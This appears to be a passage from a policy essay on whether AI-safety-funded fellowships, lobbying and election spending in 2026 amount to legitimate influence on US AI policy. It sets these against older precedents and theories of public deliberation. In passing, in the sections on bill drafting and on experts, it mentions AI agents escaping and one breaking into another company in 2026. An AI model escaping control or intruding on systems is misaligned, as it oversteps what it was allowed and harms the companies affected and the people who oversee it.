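Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in Congress. The AAAS, a scientific society, was an intermediary between the companies and lawmakers, much as Horizon was between Open Philanthropy and the hosts of its fellows. The AAAS has since added an AI group for the legislative branch to its 2026–27 programme, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Lawmakers who want an AI specialist therefore have an alternative to Horizon, though they would need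 to check who sponsors that group too.

TechCongress, a nonprofit supported by charitable foundations, works on subjects closer to Horizon's. Its sixteenth group, which started in 2026, has 15 technologists in the personal offices and committees of both chambers. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists AI and export controls among their subjects, along with data privacy, cybersecurity and energy. Export controls are the policy on which critics most suspect Horizon's fellows of influence, and a TechCongress fellow may do the same work. TechCongress announces where its fellows are serving, and the host office directs them, as it does Horizon's. An objection to the form of a Horizon placement therefore applies to TechCongress as well.

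### Schmidt and the White House science office

Schmidt's money reached the executive branch indirectly. Schmidt Futures, which Schmidt and his wife Wendy finance, calls itself a philanthropic initiative but belongs to a limited liability company. COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* explains that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the staff-exchange law, bars for-profit bodies from sponsoring people in agencies. Schmidt Futures instead gave money to the Day One Project at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could legally sponsor them.

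*Working the Refs*, a December 2022 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 24 fellows whom the federation had placed through that project at the Departments of Energy, Education, Agriculture and Transportation, among others. It called them part of Schmidt's "influence apparatus" but documented close personal ties to his organisations for only about five. Schmidt Futures replied that it was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" contributing to the project. The watchdog group answered that an article had credited Schmidt Futures with leading the project's creation, and that the federation listed it first among its funders.

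Outsiders can't determine how much of the money came from Schmidt, because a for-profit company doesn't have to tell the tax authorities whom it supports. Horizon's donors do appear in tax filings, though only after a delay.

The evidence is better for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Grassley (2023), a letter to the office from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, quotes an August 2021 White House email that Politico obtained. In the email, an official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a former Biden adviser, who was to join the science office as a Day One fellow. Six weeks into the fellowship, the adviser became the office's acting chief of staff, and the outside funding ended.

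The office's lawyers objected to these arrangements. They urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. The office's general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint. These objections carry more weight than the watchdog's because they came from people whose job was to apply the ethics rules and who could see the paperwork.

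The main worry was Schmidt's private investments, which included Rebellion Defense, a company that builds AI for the military. The Tech Transparency Project noted that one of the federation's fellows was to work on AI and immigration at an agency that appeared to be a Rebellion customer. But it did not show that any fellow had influenced a contract. Like the evidence The Citizens assembled about the British taskforce, its evidence shows only that a conflict of interest was possible.

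Grassley wrote to ten agencies in January 2023 to demand lists of the fellows, their job duties and the written agreement behind each placement. The agreements would have been the most useful, because agencies must record in them how the conflict-of-interest laws apply. But Democrats controlled the Senate, and COSSA, an association of social science bodies, doubted that the inquiry would get far.

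Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, from 2018 to 2021. The commission refused to open its meetings and records until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to. It withheld all of a 38-page disclosure of Schmidt's finances. In 2021 the commission announced on Twitter that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills". Nobody has credibly claimed as much for the AI safety network. The commission's recommendations also pushed in a different direction, towards spending more on AI to compete with China.

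Schmidt and Moskovitz, both technology billionaires, each funded a nonprofit that paid people to work inside government under the same personnel law, so Venkatasubramanian was right about the mechanism. Their financial interests differed more. Schmidt held a range of AI investments that federal spending could help, while Moskovitz then had one large AI stake, in Anthropic.

### Bloomberg's lawyers in attorneys general's offices

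Each American state has an attorney general, usually elected, who can sue companies and the federal government on the state's behalf. In August 2017, seven months into Trump's first term, NYU Law announced a State Energy & Environmental Impact Center to help attorneys general "fight against regulatory roll-backs". Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, provided the initial funding. Clark (2022), in *State AGs rebuked for ‘soliciting billionaires’ in climate cases*, put the grant at $6 million, while the Washington Free Beacon's *Bloomberg-Backed Green Group Places Officials in State Agencies* reported two grants worth $5.6 million.

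The centre recruited lawyers, paid their salaries and lent them to attorneys general whose offices had applied. The lawyers served as special assistants on climate, energy and environmental cases. State Impact Center's *Seven Attorney General Offices Selected to Participate* (2017) named the first seven offices. State Impact Center's *Three More Attorneys General Selected to Boost Legal Work* (2017) added Pennsylvania, Oregon and Virginia, whose fellows were to have five to ten years' experience. By October 2018 the programme had 14 fellows in nine states and Washington, DC, according to RealClearInvestigations (2018). The Washington Free Beacon reported that it later spread to state agencies that regulate energy companies.

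Horizon says it refuses donors who want specific policy outcomes. The NYU centre declared a policy aim from the start, and a Bloomberg Philanthropies official sat on the advisory council that was to guide the hiring of fellows. But the attorneys general claimed the same control over their fellows that Horizon's hosts do. Bethany Davis Noll, the centre's director, said the offices alone directed the fellows' work and the fellows owed them their loyalty. A spokesman for New Mexico's attorney general told The Washington Times (2019) that NYU did not supervise or control the office's staff.

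The centre announced the participating offices and the donor. The Office of the New York State Attorney General told applicants in a job advert, *Special Assistant Attorney General* (2024), that the post was an NYU fellowship. The terms of the arrangement were harder to get. Chris Horner, a conservative lawyer, sent public records requests to several states, and another conservative group sued Massachusetts for documents. When the same group sued Minnesota, several Republican attorneys general joined Democrats in a brief supporting the state's refusal, because they too wanted to share draft litigation privately.

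The political fight went much further than anything Horizon has faced:

- Virginia, one of the ten offices chosen in 2017, passed a law in 2019 requiring lawyers in the attorney general's office to be public employees on public pay.
- Oregon's legislative lawyers advised that the arrangement was illegal. The state's deputy attorney general replied that they had read the wrong section of the law.
- A Minnesota bill that would have barred outside lawyers died in 2022.
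- Wisconsin dairy farmers sued their attorney general in 2025, arguing that the agreement with NYU violated their rights to due process and equal protection.

In July 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025), under its Republican chairman James Comer, demanded the centre's communications with the offices and with Bloomberg's foundation. Comer's letter misdates the centre's founding by a year, and much of it attacks climate policy. His best point is that there were "no known examples" of fellows in Republican offices. The centre called itself nonpartisan, but its stated aim was to resist what a Republican administration was doing, so Republican offices had little reason to apply. By contrast, Horizon has placed more of its congressional fellows with Republicans than with Democrats.

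*In the Crosshairs* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, treated the House investigation as part of a campaign against law schools and as a backhanded admission that they were making a difference. That may well be so, but anyone who thinks a programme changes how a state uses its power to sue has more reason to ask who pays for it.

The centre closed in late August 2026, according to Catenacci's *Bloomberg-Backed Climate Group Paying Salaries of Democratic State AG Officials* (2026), published three weeks later. It had updated its public database until 31 August. The House inquiry and the Wisconsin lawsuit are obvious possible causes, but the timing alone can't show whether they led to the closure. The programme may not be over, since *Vermont college hosts program that placed climate fellows in attorneys general offices* (The College Fix, 2026) reported on 3 December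 that it has a host in Vermont.

The fellows' work was easier to challenge than a congressional fellow's. A lawsuit is public, the defendant can answer every paragraph, and a judge decides the case, whereas no one has a right to reply to a memo that a congressional fellow writes for a senator.

### What companies spend on lobbyists

Companies reach officials mainly through lobbyists. A firm that lobbies the federal government must report every quarter how much it spent, who lobbied for it and on which subjects. The latest year with complete reports is 2025, because the last reports for 2026 are not due until January 2027.

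In those reports, Meta put its 2025 lobbying spending at about $26 million, up from $24 million the year before. OpenAI's rose from $1.76 million to about $3 million, and Anthropic's from $720,000 to about the same amount. Nvidia reported $640,000 in 2024 and several times that in 2025, when it was opposing limits on its sales to China. Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, counted about 65 lobbyists working for Meta in 2024, or one for every eight members of Congress. Much of Meta's spending concerns subjects other than AI, such as children's safety and privacy, and the reports don't break down the total by subject.

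Parts of the AI safety network also lobby, including an arm of the Center for AI Safety, but on a far smaller scale than Meta. The network looks insignificant if you consider only the lobbying register.

The register omits most of the network's spending, though, because that spending does not count as lobbying. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, or about $10 million a year, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbyists in 2025. Neither this money nor Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND appear in the register. Horizon's fellows work for their hosts, and RAND says it gives expert advice.

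Companies also spend money that doesn't appear in the lobbying register, including on trade associations, university research and, as Politico found, some of the AAAS's AI fellows. A chief executive who occasionally sees the president usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. Any total for either side is therefore too low, and nobody has produced totals that count both sides the same way.

Zwetsloot has used the companies' strength as an argument for fellowships. He told Politico that government offices need permanent experts of their own, partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". He has a point, since an aide with nobody to consult about chips is likely to hear first from the company that sells them. But the argument is strongest when the fellow's backers and the companies want different things, and on export controls Anthropic and much of the network want the same thing.

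Lobbyists are also at a disadvantage to fellows because everyone in the meeting knows who the client is and can discount the advice accordingly. A fellow works in the office every day, uses its email and signs memos as one of the staff, so colleagues may forget that someone else pays the salary. The office gains if this makes the fellow's advice more candid, but any slant is also harder to notice.

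### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's largest political investment in 2026 was in elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

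On 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, compared its filings with those of the committees on the other side:

| Committee | Known backers | Money reported or announced by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, Brockman | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left, no new donations to the main committee in the last quarter |
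| Public First and Public First Action | Anthropic | A further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener; a $15 million project aimed at conservatives |
| Guardrails Alliance | Donors who favour AI safety | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | Donors who favour AI safety | $4 million in spending announced |

Leading the Future's spending and remaining funds together came to less than half of the sum it started with. This is partly because Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. A spokesman for Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin think the committee courted donors from both parties and then made partisan choices.

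Leading the Future's biggest campaign was against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. It spent $8.2 million, more than a quarter of its total, and Bores lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is willing to outspend Leading the Future. The table doesn't support this over the whole campaign. Their conclusion fits the last weeks better, when Leading the Future reported about $4.65 million in a month, against the $4 million that Tomorrow Together announced and Public First's $3 million for Wiener. The two writers are somewhat involved in the story, since they credit their own outlet's reporting with some of the backlash at OpenAI.

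The money on the safety side also comes largely from the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, about six times what it spent on lobbying in all of 2025, and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic have given to committees opposing Leading the Future. In July Public First Action put $15 million into winning over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic is now openly funding a political campaign whose goals the network largely shares, whereas in 2023 critics who saw the network as a front for the company had to rely on marriages, shared houses and board seats as evidence.

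Campaign spending is easier to judge than a fellowship because super PACs must name their donors and report whom they support or oppose. Voters can consider who paid for an advertisement, and opponents can run their own. But groups organised like Public First Action can usually keep their donors private, and the public knows about Anthropic's gift to the group because the company announced it.

Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and who helped found the House's AI safety caucus a month after the spending. That is a strange use of money raised to stop regulation, unless the committee wanted good relations with a member who would be influential on AI.

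### Who gets a senior meeting

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran a field experiment to test whether donors get better access. They published it in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal political group that wanted members of Congress to co-sponsor a bill. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, for a meeting with some of its supporters in the member's district.

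The supporters had all given money to campaigns. Some offices, chosen at random, received a request that described the supporters as local campaign donors, and the others received one that described them as local constituents. Both descriptions were true and the requests were otherwise the same, so any difference in how the offices responded came from knowing about the donations.

The member or chief of staff took part in 2.4% of cases when the office thought it was dealing with ordinary constituents, and in 12.5% when it knew they were donors. Members and senior staff as a whole made themselves available three to four times as often for donors.

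The percentages come from small numbers, about three offices in one group and eight in the other. Most offices did not offer anyone a meeting with the member or chief of staff. The experiment involved one organization, one bill and one party, and it measured who came to the meeting, not whether the member later supported the bill. But the random assignment rules out the usual objection that donors and members meet because they already agree. No study of AI fellows provides evidence this strong.

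This is a more realistic standard for judging the network than a Congress where everyone gets the same hearing. A constituent who writes in about a bill can expect to reach a junior aide at best, and money improves the odds of reaching someone more senior. By that standard, it is not especially scandalous that 40 congressional aides received RAND's licensing proposal, or that senators heard the network's experts at the Insight Forums. Fellows are different because they already work inside government and don't need to ask for a meeting.

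### Five routes and the four tests

The table compares five common routes on the tests of authorisation, disclosure, equal access and contestability. Each row describes the typical case, and individual programmes can do better or worse.

| Route | Authorisation | Disclosure | Equal access | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety fellowship, such as Horizon | Officials accept each fellow, but a private body picks the pool | Names public; main donor's share emerges late | Offices of both parties benefit; rival views have had less money | Weak until a bill or rule appears |
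| Neutral science fellowship, such as the AAAS | Officials accept each fellow; many societies do the picking | Names and sponsors usually public | Broad among scientists, little for anyone else | Weak until a bill or rule appears |
| Single-donor cause fellowship, such as the NYU centre | Attorneys general apply for and direct the fellows | Donor and offices public; terms often need a records request | One party in practice | Strong for lawsuits, which opponents answer in court |
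| Company lobbyist | Officials choose whom to meet and keep the decision | Client, spending and subjects public; meetings and advice not | Favours whoever can pay | Weak in private, better at hearings |
| Think tank | Officials may ask for advice or receive it unasked | Varies; donors often public, briefings rarely | Depends on which subjects donors fund | Strong for published papers, weak for private drafts |

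Horizon does no worse than the AAAS on most of these measures. Both need an official's approval, both leave the fellow's advice unpublished, and both make the fellow's name public. They differ in who chooses the fellows and how many funders they have. The single-donor programme is the easiest to criticise on equal access but did best on contestability, because its fellows' work ended up in court.

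Lobbyists disclose more than many people would expect. The public can look up how much Nvidia spent on lobbying last quarter, but not who donated to Horizon in the same three months.

### A common practice and a crowded donor list

Most of what the network does is therefore ordinary. Universities, scientific societies, billionaires and companies have all paid people to work in government or given it advice, and many have been vague about the money. The network is unusual in how much of a young field depended on one donor. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows in Senate offices and also for fellows and research at RAND and CSET, two organizations an office might consult to check its fellow's advice.

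Suppose an aide asks three experts to review a fellow's draft, and each has a one-in-five chance of sharing the fellow's blind spot. If the experts come from unrelated backgrounds, the chance that all three miss the problem is 0.8%. If the same programmes trained them, the same donor pays them and they read the same papers, the chance could be close to 20%, even if all three are honest. An aide who doubts a geologist's advice on mining can ask mining companies, other societies and a federal geological survey. On catastrophic AI risk in 2023, an aide could ask the network's experts and the companies' experts, who had ties to one another, or a smaller group of academic critics with much less money.

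The AAAS now has its own AI cohort, TechCongress covers AI every year, and Andreessen Horowitz has spent heavily in elections to promote the view opposite to the network's. The network's share of the AI expertise available to Congress has probably fallen since 2023, even though its main donor's spending has grown.

Precedents are only a partial defence of the network, because a common practice can still be a bad one. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University who studies attorneys general, said of the Bloomberg fellowships, "Even if it's legal, it's concerning to me." Zwetsloot has said he hopes for a day when programmes like Horizon's "are no longer necessary", which suggests he sees them as a stopgap. The AAAS programme, one of the oldest precedents, is not entirely reassuring on that point, since it has sent 53 classes to Washington and congressional offices still have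 few scientists of their own.

Annette Meeks, who runs the conservative Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, asked Minnesota legislators to imagine the National Rifle Association offering a Republican attorney general two full-time employees. A similar test of consistency for AI would be to imagine an Nvidia-funded nonprofit placing "chip policy fellows" in Senate offices on the same terms as Horizon, with hosts in charge, biographies online and no official position on export controls. Many people in the AI safety network would object. They could fairly answer that Nvidia sells chips, while Moskovitz no longer holds Anthropic shares for himself. That difference matters for private profit, but not for whether the public can see the money in time or whether anyone else can afford to send a fellow.

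Few people apply this test to their own side. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's Democratic attorney general, told the sponsor of the bill against him that the source of the NYU lawyers' pay was "irrelevant". Yet he also rightly complained that Meeks's group had taken $10,000 from the American Petroleum Institute and $47,000 from the Koch family's foundation, two donors with ties to the companies he was suing.

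## Whether private access bypasses public deliberation

Precedents answer the complaint that the AI safety network behaves unusually. They don't answer the complaint that officials should not settle questions this large in private, whoever pays for the advice. David Skaggs, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Josh Hawley each voiced part of that complaint in 2023. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Open debate should shape decisions of great public importance.
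2. The network shapes such decisions through channels that the public can neither see nor enter.
3. Influence that avoids open debate in this way is illegitimate, whether or not the advice is good.
4. So the network's influence is illegitimate, even if its advice is right.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which critics tend to leave out. That step also makes the charge hard to rebut by pointing to good results, such as a sensible licensing threshold, because doing so addresses a different objection.

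### How much of the debate has to be open

Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with publicity. *On Secrecy* (Tian 2025), a philosophy thesis on closed government, contrasts this view with Dennis Thompson's point that governments could not carry out some policies, or not as well, if they made them public. Limits on chip exports are one example. The first premise therefore can't require officials to do everything in the open.

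In 2004, the political theorist Simone Chambers asked how secrecy affects the quality of an argument. As Tian explains it, she distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Public reason consists of reasons that everyone affected by a policy could accept and that a speaker could defend in front of them. Plebiscitory reason looks similar but is shallower, because politicians facing cameras and elections drop the difficult parts of an argument and say what will please the audience. Private reason relies on special interests, or on the values of one sect or culture, which outsiders have no reason to accept.

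Meeting in private therefore makes plebiscitory reason less likely, because participants can admit doubts and change their minds. But it makes private reason more likely, because they no longer have to justify themselves to a wider audience. The theorist Jon Elster described a related trade-off, in which publicity tends to make people argue and secrecy tends to make them bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts its discussion of public deliberation from another of his ideas, the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", which is that even selfish speakers have to appeal to the common good in public, and this limits what they can ask for.

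Chambers argued that a closed meeting needs participants with a range of views, so that no narrow group can rely on reasons that only its members share. She didn't conclude that all deliberation should be public.

Chambers's argument gives private briefings only limited support, because it concerns people with different views deliberating behind closed doors. A briefing usually consists of one organisation explaining its position to an official. The official may ask franker questions than at a hearing, but nobody present has a reason to point out, for example, that a proposed rule would also cover university laboratories. The Senate's Insight Forums came closer to meeting Chambers's condition because their guest list was more mixed.

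Private reason is a particular worry with this network because some of its members hold unusual values. A longtermist adviser might support a rule mainly because it would protect people who will live thousands of years from now, and most voters probably don't give those people the same weight. In private, the adviser could argue for the rule on that basis alone. But Jason Matheny and others argued for licensing at public hearings, so the network has at least defended its main proposals in front of people who don't share its philosophy.

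Brian Kogelmann defends secrecy on different grounds, arguing that it can make citizens more equal. Rich donors and organised groups have the resources to watch how legislators vote and to reward or punish them, while most citizens don't. His example, in Tian's summary, is the National Rifle Association, which rates members of Congress on gun control so that its own members know more about these legislators than the average constituent does. If legislators voted and deliberated in secret, donors could not check whether they were getting what they wanted.

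A private briefing has the opposite effect, because the funded group takes part and everyone else is excluded. Kogelmann's argument might count against ControlAI's published list of supporters, which works a little like the rifle association's ratings. But anyone can read ControlAI's list, so it gives the group less of an information advantage.

### What the public can see in late 2026

It is hard to argue that the network has kept the debate over AI policy from the public. Voters saw campaign advertisements on the subject in the autumn, and they can read several bills before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence.

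The drafting is much less visible. In November 2026 ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post, urged people who work in AI to meet congressional staff because the final text of any bill was still open. The post gives an example that its author learned about in conversation with people involved in writing bills. Some of them want the government to license "independent verification organizations" to evaluate AI companies. Under some of the draft conditions, an evaluator would have to:

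- be a for-profit organisation;
- wait for a set period before hiring anyone who had left a leading AI company;
- refuse money from funders with ties to those companies.

The conditions might exclude METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that belong to the network or work closely with it. The third condition could rule out any group that Coefficient Giving funds, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The post calls the reasoning behind the draft "ludicrous", although a critic such as Tim Stretton might find that condition sensible.

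Readers of the post can't judge the draft for themselves because the author heard the conditions in conversation and had no text to publish. The author also couldn't name the people involved, since the event followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

This illustrates the second premise well, but here a member of the network is complaining about private drafting by others. Few people outside Congress can see how a bill takes shape, and the network is sometimes among those shut out. The premise is therefore largely true of the wording of laws but largely false of the subject as a whole. The wording matters a great deal here because a single line could decide who investigates the next escaped AI agent.

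### Exclusion and pretence

The third premise is the most controversial, because people often influence governments in private and this is not usually considered illegitimate. *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?* (Warren, 2004) offers a way to tell which private influence is wrong.

Political corruption usually means that officials break public rules for private gain. Warren accepts this definition for bureaucracies, where every office has a clear purpose and code of conduct. He thinks it works badly for politics, where people dispute what the rules and purposes should be. In politics, he defines corruption as the duplicitous violation of the democratic norm of inclusion, roughly that people affected by a decision should have a chance to influence it.

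Warren's definition helps explain why the two sides in 2023 didn't address each other's arguments. Stretton called the fellowships a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it was misguided to think money motivated anyone. Both were thinking of private gain. Under Warren's definition, an entirely selfless donor could still corrupt a decision, so it doesn't matter whether Moskovitz stood to profit.

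Excluding the public is duplicitous only when it involves a pretence, such as inviting comments on a clause that the committee has already settled with one adviser. A committee that announces a closed session on chip smuggling excludes the public without deceiving anyone.

The third premise is therefore too broad. Private influence becomes illegitimate when it shuts out people with a claim to be heard while officials or advisers keep up an appearance of open debate. Under this narrower premise, the host office is often responsible for any pretence, because advisers usually don't run the hearings or publish the drafts. Critics have written far more about the network than about the lawmakers who accepted its help.

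### Elected officials, experts and companies

The usual reply to the charge that private access bypasses public deliberation is that elected officials still decide. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on how experts affect international policy, accepts this but explains that it may not settle much, because experts can narrow a choice by telling officials which options are not viable. He cites the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

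An adviser might ask a senator whether to require licenses for AI models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The senator can freely choose either threshold, but the adviser hasn't offered rules on how landlords and employers use AI, whatever the size of the model, which a critic like Deborah Raji might have preferred.

The reply also assumes that voters will hold the officials to account. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their top two issues when choosing a candidate, but only about 2% did both. That share may have risen since an AI agent broke into another company in July. Still, lawmakers who accept bad advice on AI have had little reason to fear losing votes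 over it. The LessWrong post treats the low priority voters give AI as an opportunity, because it makes the text of bills easier to change.

Another reply is that expertise has to enter government somehow, which Haas also supports. He argues that officials who don't understand a technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, need someone to interpret it. They turn, often after a crisis, to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The experts' influence lasts longer if they get posts inside government, as some of the AI safety network's researchers did in Britain.

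Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups partly by what their members agree on:

| | Shared beliefs about cause and effect | No shared beliefs about cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| No shared values | Discipline or profession | Legislators and government agencies |

Haas also argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the whaling dispute, he classes the whale scientists as an epistemic community, the industry's managers as an economic interest group and the environmentalists as a lobby.

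The AI safety network only partly fits this description. Its members broadly share a goal and a policy project. They agree less about cause and effect, and even Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often disagreed about AI. Shared standards of evidence are even harder to establish, because nobody can observe how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation. Other qualified computer scientists, including Raji and Venkatasubramanian, disputed the network's priorities in 2023. At that time the network was probably more like a social movement with many expert members than like the ozone scientists. Tests of AI models and the escapes of 2026 have since given researchers more evidence to agree on.

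If experts in a field broadly agree, a minister who hears one of them has heard most of what the field would say, but if they disagree, the minister needs to hear the others as well. Haas says he is concerned with expert communities' political influence and does not claim that they are right. He also notes that policies based on technical advice still determine who gets what, and that earlier studies found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived, a pattern that Biden's AI order fits.

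The appeal to expertise therefore justifies consulting the network but does little to justify hiding the consultation. Ferejohn makes a similar distinction in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, writing that effective policy sometimes requires closed sessions among experts but that closed processes can be "abusive to the interests of those outside the chamber".

Defenders also warn that without the network, lawmakers would hear only from companies. The LessWrong post makes a version of this argument, pointing out that the companies' policy teams and lobbyists each have their own agendas and that congressional staff often don't know whom to trust. This is a good reason for the network to be in Washington, and losing it would make many offices more dependent on the firms they regulate. But universities, unions, civil rights groups and the Government Accountability Office can also advise lawmakers,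 so the network is not the only alternative to the companies.

### What a worried public authorises

The network can now point to a September 2026 *Politico* poll, cited by Forlini, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The polling company Public First, which has no connection to Anthropic's similarly named campaign group, ran the poll online from 13 to 15 September. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one, and 7% saw none. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency and not an outlet to rely on alone, but its first two figures add up to the same 63%.

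The timing may have raised the numbers, since The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that the poll followed warnings from industry figures. But other polls that autumn found similar worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found little confidence in either party to manage AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans.

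These results are good evidence against the view that only a tiny sect shares the network's concerns, but they don't authorise its methods.

Agreement about a danger doesn't settle what to do about it. In the same *Politico* poll, 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced AI and 31% wanted development to continue. To make AI safer, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37% would rather take the risk to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Brian O'Neill, the computer scientist who commented on the Quinnipiac poll for the pollsters, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A lawmaker could act on these opinions with a pause, a testing regime or tougher laws against fraud, so an adviser who drafts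 one of them is making a choice that the public has not made.

Even if most people supported a particular remedy, that wouldn't show who should write it, or how. In the high street example from the start, two-thirds of residents might want fewer accidents, but that wouldn't mean they had asked a cycling charity to draw up the road plan, least of all without telling them. Most Americans support background checks on gun sales. Few gun owners would accept that this entitles a gun-control charity to give aides a draft bill and ask them to keep it quiet.

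Tian defends a stronger version of the reply, using Thomas Christiano's theory that citizens set a society's basic aims and politicians choose the means. Tian argues that politicians may therefore work out the means in private. If voters have chosen the aim of avoiding an AI catastrophe, the details can be left to people who understand them. This is plausible for details that affect few people or that nobody disputes, but much of the dispute in AI policy is about means. The choice of whether to license open models, for instance, determines who may build AI. Tian's argument also gives this freedom to elected representatives, not to a foundation that funds their advisers.

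The network's defenders can't easily rely on both the polls and Alexander Berger's defence of philanthropy, which is that it supports causes a majority would not vote for. If most people already agree, it is harder to explain why the case needs a private channel. The best answer is that agreement is broad but shallow, as Jain's poll suggests, so someone has to turn a vague worry into workable law. Elected officials can do some of this in public. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing regime, a proposal that voters and companies could challenge the day he made it.

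### Doubts inside the movement

Some people who share the network's fears have criticised its methods. In the 2024 LessWrong post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its strategies tend to increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who already worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel great urgency and reason explicitly about what will be most effective.

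Ngo's second claim was that societies defend themselves against groups that appear to be gathering power. Outsiders can't see motives, and a group that wants influence to save the world behaves much like one that wants influence for its own sake. He listed hostile press coverage and criticism of billionaire philanthropy among the reactions the community had already faced. He suggested that it should focus more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public, and that decision-makers' general competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI.

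An obvious reply is that nobody achieves anything in politics without some power, and Ngo partly accepted this in the post. A campaign against malaria, for example, also raises money and lobbies ministers. Ngo's point about competence fits fairly well with Horizon's stated approach to choosing fellows.

Events since then offer mixed support for his prediction. Private access provoked resistance in 2023, when the House Science Committee sent a letter about RAND. But the much larger attack of September 2026 followed Dario Amodei's public remarks about pacing AI development. The administration used examples of quiet influence in its campaign, but that influence doesn't seem to have started it.

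Others in the movement want it to rely less on private influence and more on public campaigning. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued for this in her 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*. A public campaign is contestable almost by definition, because opponents hear the argument when everyone else does. It can also survive a change of government better than contacts in the White House can.

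The objections to public campaigning are mostly practical. Campaigners have to simplify, and a slogan about extinction comes close to what Chambers called plebiscitory reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting engagement. A public fight can also turn an issue partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. Nobody has shown that campaigning caused the gap, and conservatives are about as worried as before. But a lawmaker from a conservative district may find it riskier to support an AI safety bill if voters come to see AI safety as a liberal cause. Forlini also reports a fear that the administration's attacks could break up the common ground forming between the parties.

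The LessWrong post from November, addressed to people who work full-time in AI, argues for more private contact. It estimates that learning what the bills do and meeting a local representative's staff takes several hours, and it advises readers to bring a memo of up to three pages and say that they live in the district. Any constituent can do this, and many do on other subjects. These meetings are private, but they don't depend on a donor paying anyone's salary. A former AI company employee's advantage in such a meeting comes from knowledge, which is easier to justify than an advantage from money.

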